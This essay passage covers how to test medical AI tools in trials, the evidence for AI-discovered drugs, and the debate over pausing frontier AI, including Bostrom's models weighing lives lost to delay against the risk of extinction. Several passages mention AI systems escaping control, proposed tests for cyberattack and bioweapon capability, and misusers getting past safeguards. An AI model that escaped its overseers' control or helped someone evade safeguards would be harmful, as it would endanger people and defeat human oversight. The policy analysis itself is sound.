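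A general-purpose tool also has no obvious main outcome. AI Consult might catch a heart defect in one patient and an unsuitable antibiotic in the next, and each kind of benefit is too rare to measure alone. The usual answer is a composite outcome such as treatment failure, which combines many kinds of bad event. But if the tool prevents 40% of the failures in conditions that account for a third of them, and has no effect on the others, total failures fall by only 13%. The Kenyan clinics would have needed 139,000 patients to detect an effect of about that size. Agweyu and colleagues regard the best main outcome for such tools as an open question. A reasonable compromise is to choose in advance a few common conditions where good care is known to matter, such as high blood pressure and childhood pneumonia, and to count deaths and hospital admissions as a check on safety.

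### Reporting standards

Readers can judge these matters only if investigators report them, and several checklists now set out what a paper should contain. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, extends the standard checklist for randomised trials with items on the model's type, purpose and version, how people worked with it, and what errors it made. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers small early studies in which clinicians first use a tool on real patients, with particular attention to safety and to how users respond. STARD-AI, from 2025, covers accuracy studies and includes items on where the test cases came from and how researchers established the reference diagnosis.

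In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI and published their instructions to the model and its settings. They also listed the number of patients in each group at each clinic, so readers can see that the groups were treated in different places. Following a reporting checklist helps readers judge a study, but it doesn't fix a weak design such as a before-and-after comparison.

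### The cost of waiting

Some doctors and developers object that trials of AI tools are too slow, too large or unethical. The strongest form of the objection is that patients die during a trial who would have lived with the tool. If a group of hospitals admits 100,000 patients a year and a warning tool reduces deaths from 4.3% to 3.6%, as in Taiwan, each year without the tool means 700 more deaths. A one-year trial that gives the tool to half the patients means 350 more deaths than giving it to everyone, and by the time the results appear the developer will have a better version. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review, raises a related problem about consent. Randomised trials normally require equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which group will do better. It is uncomfortable to withhold a computer's prediction that a patient has sepsis because the patient is in the control group.

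The objection depends on the tool working, and tools that look certain to help have often helped less than expected. One example is software that moves abnormal chest X-rays to the front of the radiologist's queue. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the LungIMPACT trial, reports that this software sped up radiologists' reports at five NHS trusts but did not significantly shorten the time to a diagnosis of lung cancer. The rest of the pathway stayed the same, and patients presumably waited there instead.

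The benefit lost by waiting for a trial must be weighed against the harm of adopting a useless tool, which can last much longer. Let *q* be the probability that the tool works, *b* its yearly benefit if it does, and *h* the yearly harm of using it if it doesn't, through false alarms, wasted money and neglect of better options. A one-year trial that gives the tool to half the patients forgoes an expected benefit of about *q* × *b* ÷ 2. Skipping the trial risks leaving a useless tool in place for, say, ten years, with an expected harm of about (1 − *q*) × 10 × *h*. American clinics kept using computer-aided mammography for about 20 years. Even if the tool has an 80% chance of working, the trial is worth running when *h* is more than about a fifth of *b*. If *h* is tiny, as with software that suggests a few extra diagnoses to a doctor who is already stuck, a trial may not be worth the delay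 and effort.

A trial often doesn't have to delay a tool's rollout. Hospitals rarely all install software on the same day, because trainers and technicians can only be in one place at a time. If some hospitals must wait anyway, choosing the order at random creates a stepped-wedge trial without denying the tool to any of them. The New Jersey hospitals could have done this at little extra cost.

Researchers can address the complaint that trial results go out of date by testing a class of tools together. They randomise patients between usual care and any of several products that do the same job. Testing four products against a shared control group takes five groups, whereas four separate trials would take eight. EDITH, a British trial announced in 2025, is to test several mammography products in nearly 700,000 women. A finding about the class should still apply after one product is replaced,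 provided that the new one passes the accuracy test the old ones passed. A bad product can go unnoticed in an average, so the trial also has to report each product's results separately, though these will be less precise.

The size of trials is the easiest problem to fix. Investigators can enrol high-risk patients, for whom bad outcomes are common, and randomise only when the tool flags something. Suppose a tool raises an alert for 10% of a hospital's patients, 20% of those patients die, and seeing the alert would cut that to 15%. Of the patients without an alert, 2% die whether or not the tool is used. A trial of all patients has to detect a fall in deaths from 3.8% to 3.3%, which takes about 43,000 people. A trial that randomises whether the doctor sees each alert needs only 1,800, whom a hospital would find among 18,000 admissions.

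People worry about consent in a trial that withholds alerts from the control group, because the software has already flagged those patients. But they get the care that everyone got before the software existed, and an independent committee can stop the trial if the alert group is clearly doing better. When the hospital doesn't know whether alerts help, switching them on for everyone is also an experiment on patients, and it won't show whether the alerts help.

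Much of the delay comes from analysis and publication rather than from the trials themselves. The Kenyan team enrolled its patients in 12 weeks and followed each for two weeks. It submitted the paper about five months after enrolment ended, and the journal took almost six more months to accept it. Investigators who write the analysis program before the data arrive and post their results when they submit the paper could report within a few months of the last patient, while the model they tested is still in use.

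## From medical benefit to the case for faster AI development

People who object to trials of AI tools point to the patients who die while a trial runs. The same reasoning, applied to AI development as a whole, implies that anything that slows it leads to more deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a stark version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and he argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, might find ways to prevent most of those deaths. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warned in a 2025 book that building superintelligence would kill everyone. Bostrom answers that without it, everyone alive today will die within a few decades anyway.

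The dispute has reached politics. In August 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about a pause in AI. He said their companies were losing control of the technology and that AI-made viruses could lead to weapons that kill tens of millions of people. The same month, Fortune (2026) reported the opposite worry from David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI. Sacks expects a regulator to create long queues of models waiting for approval, while China carries on without such a regulator.

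To show that slowing AI costs lives, someone has to establish five things:

1. AI of some kind improves what happens to patients.
2. The improvement holds when millions of people depend on it.
3. The pause, licence or test under discussion would delay that kind of AI.
4. Nothing else would bring the same improvement in the meantime.
5. The delay costs more lives than it saves by making AI less dangerous.

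All five have to be true of the same AI, and people who make the argument often switch between kinds of AI. Some mean the diagnostic tools that hospitals already use, others mean general chatbots, and Bostrom means future systems that would do medical research largely by themselves. In August 2026 many people in Silicon Valley credited AI with a Moderna cancer vaccine. The news site Transformer pointed out that the vaccine's first trial in people began in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and that its developers had used the sort of machine learning found in almost all large-scale biomedical research. The vaccine shows the value of ordinary machine learning, which a pause on frontier models would not affect.

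### What each kind of AI has done for patients

Diagnostic tools have the best evidence. A few, such as an ECG warning system in Taiwan and stroke software in China, have helped patients in hospital trials. The evidence for chatbots is still mostly anecdotes and experiments using written cases.

For research systems, the best support is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted shapes for every protein in the human body. Researchers had needed about 50 years to work out half of them by hand. But as Transformer notes, AlphaFold had unusual advantages. It learned from a large, clean public collection of known structures, and scientists already knew how to check its answers. Nobody has a comparable collection for cancer, which is more than 200 diseases. The most important measurements, such as whether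 patients live longer, also take years.

A protein's shape is also a long way from a treatment. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), last checked on 18 November, the FDA has not yet fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. These three are among the closest:

| Drug | Condition | What AI did | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Plaque psoriasis | Helped assess over 13,000 compounds against a known target | FDA decision due in early 2027 |
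| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Optimised an antibody | Final-stage trials; main results expected in late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | Proposed both the target and the molecule | Final-stage trial; main results expected in October 2029 |

Zasocitinib works against psoriasis. In its two main trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. It also beat Sotyktu, an existing drug aimed at the same protein, in a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) puts the FDA's decision in mid-March. Approval would be good for patients, but psoriasis seldom kills, so it would be weak evidence that AI saves lives. It is also unclear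 how much credit AI deserves. Nimbus, which found the compound, combined physics-based simulation with machine learning, and its head of research says he would not call it the "first AI-approved drug".

Rentosertib has a better claim to the label. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), announced in September that the first patient had received the drug in the final-stage trial, which will compare it with a placebo in about 320 people in China for a year. In an earlier 12-week trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on the placebo. That is encouraging, but lung capacity is a stand-in measure, and a trial that small and short can't show whether patients live longer.

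Other candidates have failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes a drug for the nerve disease ALS that acted on a target identified by AI and got no further than an early trial. It also reports that AI drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1, the first small trials in people, but that the advantage might not last. Even a lasting advantage in phase 1 would raise the overall success rate only slightly. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, and about 70% of all drugs pass it. Most drugs fail later, in trials that test whether they help patients, and only about 10% get through every stage. If the phase 1 pass rate rose to 85% and nothing else changed, the overall success rate would rise from about 10% to 12%.

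The three kinds of AI have separate records, and a success for one is little evidence about the others. Software that learned from heart tracings can't design a molecule, and designing a good molecule doesn't help a chatbot ask a patient the right question. The same general models now power chatbots and assist researchers, so progress in one of these uses is a reason to expect progress in the other, but it doesn't measure how much patients benefit.

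### A century of biology in ten years

The best-known estimate of what research systems might achieve comes from Dario Amodei, who trained as a biologist and is chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. He describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" able to plan and direct experiments as well as analyse data.

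Amodei reasons from how biology has advanced. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that talent limits the rate more than luck or money does. Some discoveries also come later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took about 25 more years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so many talented researchers could pursue them at once. Amodei guesses that the rate could rise at least tenfold, but not a hundredfold, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments have to follow others.

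The history supports the idea that talent is scarce, but not the figure of ten, which Amodei presents as a guess. One piece of evidence for that figure has since appeared. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reports that Claude found a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes. If it proves usable, it would be the sort of discovery that Amodei expects to drive progress.

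In a post on X on 15 August 2026, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that "we haven’t yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He added that most people now find the claim that AI will cure cancer deceptive, and that curing it would change their minds. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that he spoke of "early glimmers" in biology and vowed to make no empty promises until there were results.

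Three months later, Amodei told investors in Anthropic's stock-market listing that AI could make cancer a thing of the past within a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the German politician and physician Karl Lauterbach and other doctors called the timeline impossible. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies, objects in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (2026) that cancer is many diseases, and he calls a cure for mental illness on that schedule a fantasy. The headlines leave out Amodei's 2024 condition that the 5 to 10 years begin only once powerful AI exists. In June 2026 he thought powerful AI was likely within a year or two if current trends continued, so the period would end between 2032 and 2038, or later if the trends slow.

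### What slows a new drug

Laboratory breakthroughs reach patients only after clinical trials, and Amodei's critics mostly disagree with him about how fast those trials can go. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he speculated that trials might take a year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that he confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. Investigators still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for the disease to run its course.

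Her example is osteoporosis, which makes bones brittle. Researchers have a very good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7% of final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. This high success rate has not been enough to attract many companies, and only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are infrequent and unpredictable, so a final trial typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

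Amodei had already answered this in 2024, arguing that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that a drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial. Suppose that 2% of patients on a placebo would break a hip within three years. A trial of a drug that halves this risk needs about 2,300 patients in each group, while a trial of one that prevents 90% of fractures needs only about 520. With 2,300 in each group, the second trial could instead finish in about eight months if the drug works from the first day.

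A drug with a spectacular effect would therefore need a much shorter trial, but certainty that a drug works would not by itself shorten the trial. If designers somehow knew that their drug halved fractures, they would still need 2,300 patients per group and three years to demonstrate it to anyone else. Eight months is also too short to reveal a side effect that appears in the second year. Amodei's forecast for trials thus depends on AI finding drugs with much larger effects than today's, which is possible but a stronger claim than that AI will find drugs faster.

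In a reply to Teslo on the Asimov Press site, a reader argues that AI as clever as the best researchers might invent quicker ways to learn about the body, such as accurate simulations or organs grown from a patient's own cells. Teslo would answer that such models have to learn from data on people, which come from trials. She wants many more early trials because they could supply these data faster than they do now.

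Faster discovery saves less time on any single drug than it seems to. Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi, in *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026), put the process from idea to pharmacy at 10 to 15 years. Amodei puts trials and review at 7 to 8. If a drug takes 13 years, of which 7.5 are trials and review, making the rest ten times faster cuts the total to about 8 years. However, many more drugs could go through at the same time, so after that first wait the number reaching patients each year might still rise sharply, if there are enough patients and clinics to test them.

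In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei therefore asks regulators to prepare for the "many instances of interventions that work really well out of the blue" that he expects, and to take them seriously, without "excessive skepticism". He proposes that they decide now what it would take to accept AI predictions of toxicity and dose, simulated control groups and new surrogate outcomes in place of slower tests. Epstein and Niazi accept part of this. They want the FDA to state which uncertainty each required test resolves, and to drop the test if a validated model resolves it equally well. They think laboratory comparison may be enough for a near-copy of an existing biological drug, but they see no substitute for a real trial of an Alzheimer's drug whose target has never been shown to matter in people.

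That distinction seems right, and the history of surrogates supports it. AI that predicted a surrogate perfectly would have recommended the heart drugs that turned out to kill patients in the CAST trial. Teslo also favours more surrogates, but she describes how it took researchers 12 years to get bone density accepted in osteoporosis trials, mostly because companies held the data separately and nobody had much reason to pay for combining them.

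### What a pause would delay

The queue Sacks describes is a real possibility. Epstein and Niazi mention that Anthropic, during a dispute with the federal government, temporarily withdrew a model with tools that might speed up drug design tenfold. Whoever was right, government action interrupted access to a model with medical uses.

However, the proposals differ a great deal in what they would delay. Amodei wants binding tests, modelled on aircraft safety, for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Independent assessors would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Stroke software in a Chinese hospital falls far below that threshold. For applications of AI such as new drugs, he worries more that regulators will slow progress than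 that they will miss a danger.

| Kind of AI | Evidence that patients benefit | What a pause on more powerful models would do |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tools | A few hospital trials | Little, since most tools run on small, specialised models |
| General chatbots | Stories and experiments on written cases | Leave current versions in use but slow their improvement |
| Research systems | Drugs still in trials | Delay most of the hoped-for gain |

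The kind of AI with the best evidence of benefit to patients is the kind that a pause would affect least. Some diagnostic tools do depend on general models. Microsoft's MAI-DxO improved when its developers moved to newer ones, and a pause would have prevented that gain. In Nairobi, however, clinicians often didn't follow the AI's sound advice, so better coaching would probably have helped more than a better model.

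The argument from delay is strongest for research systems, and even a narrow test could delay them. Knowledge of how viruses work is useful for making both vaccines and weapons, so the models with the most medical promise are probably also the most likely to fail a test for biological danger.

### Other ways to the same gain

Supporters of faster AI can reasonably doubt that medicine would do as well without it. Teslo's *Clinic-in-the-Loop* describes "Eroom's law", the observation that the inflation-adjusted cost of bringing a new drug to market has doubled about every nine years since the 1950s. That is a hundredfold rise over 60 years. Biology advanced enormously in the same period, so people working in the usual way have been getting worse at turning knowledge into drugs.

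But a good part of the cost and delay is administrative. In April 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said that 45% of the time between a drug's first trial in people and the application for its approval is "dead time" spent on paperwork and similar tasks, according to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026). If that period lasts six or seven years, halving the dead time would bring each drug to patients about a year and a half sooner. The FDA plans to remove some of the dead time with AI it already has.

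Teslo recommends Australia's system for early trials, in which an ethics committee reviews the science and investigators then notify the regulator instead of waiting for its permission. People in the industry told her that sites there start dosing patients about twice as fast as in the United States. Reforms like these would also be needed before a large number of AI-designed drugs could do much good, so they are worth making whether or not anyone pauses AI.

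Faster paperwork would not produce a treatment for a disease that nobody understands. Only research systems might deliver gains in conditions such as Alzheimer's, where decades of effort have produced little. OpenAI notes in *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) that infectious disease caused about a third of all American deaths in 1900. Medicine has changed the causes of death on that scale before, and someone who thinks AI could do it again won't see faster paperwork as a substitute.

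### Bostrom's arithmetic

Whether such a gain would justify the danger is the question that Bostrom's models address. The simplest compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 more years on average. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

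(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97%. For a smaller gain of *g* years, the limit is *g* ÷ (40 + *g*). A gain of 20 years gives 33%.

Of course, nobody has to choose between now and never. In a second model, waiting lets safety research reduce the risk, while people go on dying at a rate of one in 40 a year. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe today, *r* the speed at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The delay that gives people the longest expected lives is

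ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)] ÷ *r*,

or no delay at all if the result is negative. The last column of the table applies this formula to a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, so *r* is 0.105:

| Life expectancy after success | Highest risk worth taking, if the choice is now or never | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 8 months |
| 60 years | 33% | 11 years |
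| 41 years | 2.4% | 36 years |

If the danger and the pace of safety work are held fixed, the best delay ranges from months to decades, depending on how much AI is supposed to do for health. The case for hurrying therefore depends on the estimate of benefit. The top row applies only if AI leads to medicine that stops ageing. The findings from heart tracings in Taiwan do not help to choose between the rows. If the tools that hospitals already use added a month to everyone's life, which would be a remarkable achievement, the highest risk worth taking for them would be 0.2%.

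The model also overstates the harm of waiting in the early years. It assumes that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 years of remaining life. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population, because most people are young and most deaths come late in life. If superintelligence would end nearly all death on the day of its launch, a year's wait would deprive 0.75% of people of their long lives, and would be worth it if it cut the risk of killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. In the example behind the table, the first year of waiting cuts the risk by 2 points, from 20% to 18%, and the tenth still cuts it by nearly 0.8 points. So even if success would bring 1,400 years of life, the best delay is about ten years, compared with eight months under the constant death rate.

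If safety research made no progress during a delay in AI development, the delay would lead to more deaths without making AI safer. The speed of that progress matters as much as the size of the risk, and nobody has measured either.

### Bostrom's own qualifications

Bostrom extends the model in several directions, and some of them favour waiting. People may care less about the distant future, and with a discount of 3% a year, his formula puts the now-or-never limit at 44% instead of 97%. They may also dislike gambling with the years they have. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Allowing for this lengthens the best delay somewhat. The best delay would shrink if life after superintelligence were also much better, or if the model gave extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor, who have less time to wait and less to lose.

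Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers finish a system, when they can study it but have not yet released it. In his models, the best policy is often to move quickly to that point and then pause for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Testing during the pause also improves the outcome if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

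One of his results is that if medicine found an effective treatment for ageing without superintelligence, it would make sense to wait much longer for AI to become safe. In his example, confidence that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years might make it sensible to launch superintelligence in 50 years' time. With a 3% discount rate the effect is modest, but always in the same direction. Success in drug discovery with specialised AI would therefore be a reason to be more patient about superintelligence, though people usually draw the opposite lesson.

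He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. Governments might exempt military work, or development might move to less careful countries. A pause too early could discredit a later one that was needed, and a temporary ban could become permanent. But he warns that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. It covers only the interests of people now alive, and he leaves those of future generations to later work.

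The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks this last restriction undermines the paper. Bostrom's earlier writing on human extinction was mostly about the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Häggström regards the disclaimer as a way to publish a reckless conclusion without answering for it. If future people count, extinction is a far greater loss than the deaths of the people alive when it happens. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that from this wider perspective very long delays can be best if they reduce the risk, as he argued in 2003.

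Häggström's second objection is that the model maximises years of life, which may not be what people want. He expects most people to reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's favourite comparison is with surgery, but a surgical patient agrees to the operation, and the surgeon can say how many earlier patients died. No such figure exists for superintelligence.

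Bostrom could reply that delay also harms people who haven't consented to it, since a majority of healthy people might vote to wait while a minority dies of diseases that AI could have cured. That is a serious point, but people with a lot to gain don't always want to hurry. Emma Pierson, a professor of AI at Berkeley, carries a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. Transformer quotes her as willing to "wait a little longer for a cure", even if that means losing her fertility, if the delay allows more care. She is one person, and a poll of patients with less time left might give a different result.

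### The same standard for risks

It would be inconsistent to require a randomised trial as proof that AI saves lives but accept a forecast as proof that it could end them. Some risks can be measured directly. Investigators can count wrong diagnoses or the patients whom a chatbot tells to stay at home, and they can test whether a model can break into computer systems. Amodei opposed detailed rules in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and supported laws that made companies publish their safety tests and report serious incidents. He now thinks binding rules are justified, and cites the hacking ability of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview as the clearest evidence.

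Such a test is roughly equivalent to an accuracy study, since it measures what a model can do on set tasks. Before anyone comes to harm, somebody has to want to misuse the model, get past its safeguards, and succeed against defenders who may have AI too. Anyone who doubts that a high diagnostic score leads to healthier patients should be similarly cautious about how often a high hacking score leads to disaster.

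People can't wait for conclusive evidence that AI could cause human extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. They have to judge the risk from smaller incidents, laboratory tests and theory. This doesn't make every warning credible, but the lack of a trial can't count against the risk as it counts against the claimed benefit of a screening tool.

As with warnings about drugs, the harm a precaution could do should decide how much evidence it needs. A permanent ban would need very strong evidence because it could deny cures to everyone who will ever live, but a safety test would need much less. About 15 million people, or 0.19% of the world's population, die of all causes in three months. Even if a new model would have saved all of them, delaying it by three months for a safety test would be worthwhile if the test lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.2 percentage points.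 The delay would cause far fewer deaths if the model cured nobody for its first eight years because its drugs were in trials.

The best reply from supporters of faster development is that a pause may not make AI any safer. If China carries on, as Sacks expects, or if companies treat the test as a formality, patients wait three months longer and the risk stays the same. This is a strong objection to bad tests and one-sided pauses, so anyone who proposes a delay should say what people will learn during it and who will have the power to stop a launch.

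Advocates of caution can reply that a delayed cure still helps everyone who lives to see it, while extinction is permanent. They can also point out that trials have shown almost none of the benefits that a pause on frontier models would delay, so the case against a pause relies on forecasts such as Amodei's, about cures from systems that don't yet exist. They can then argue that anyone who trusts his judgement about those cures should also take seriously his warning that such systems could threaten humanity.
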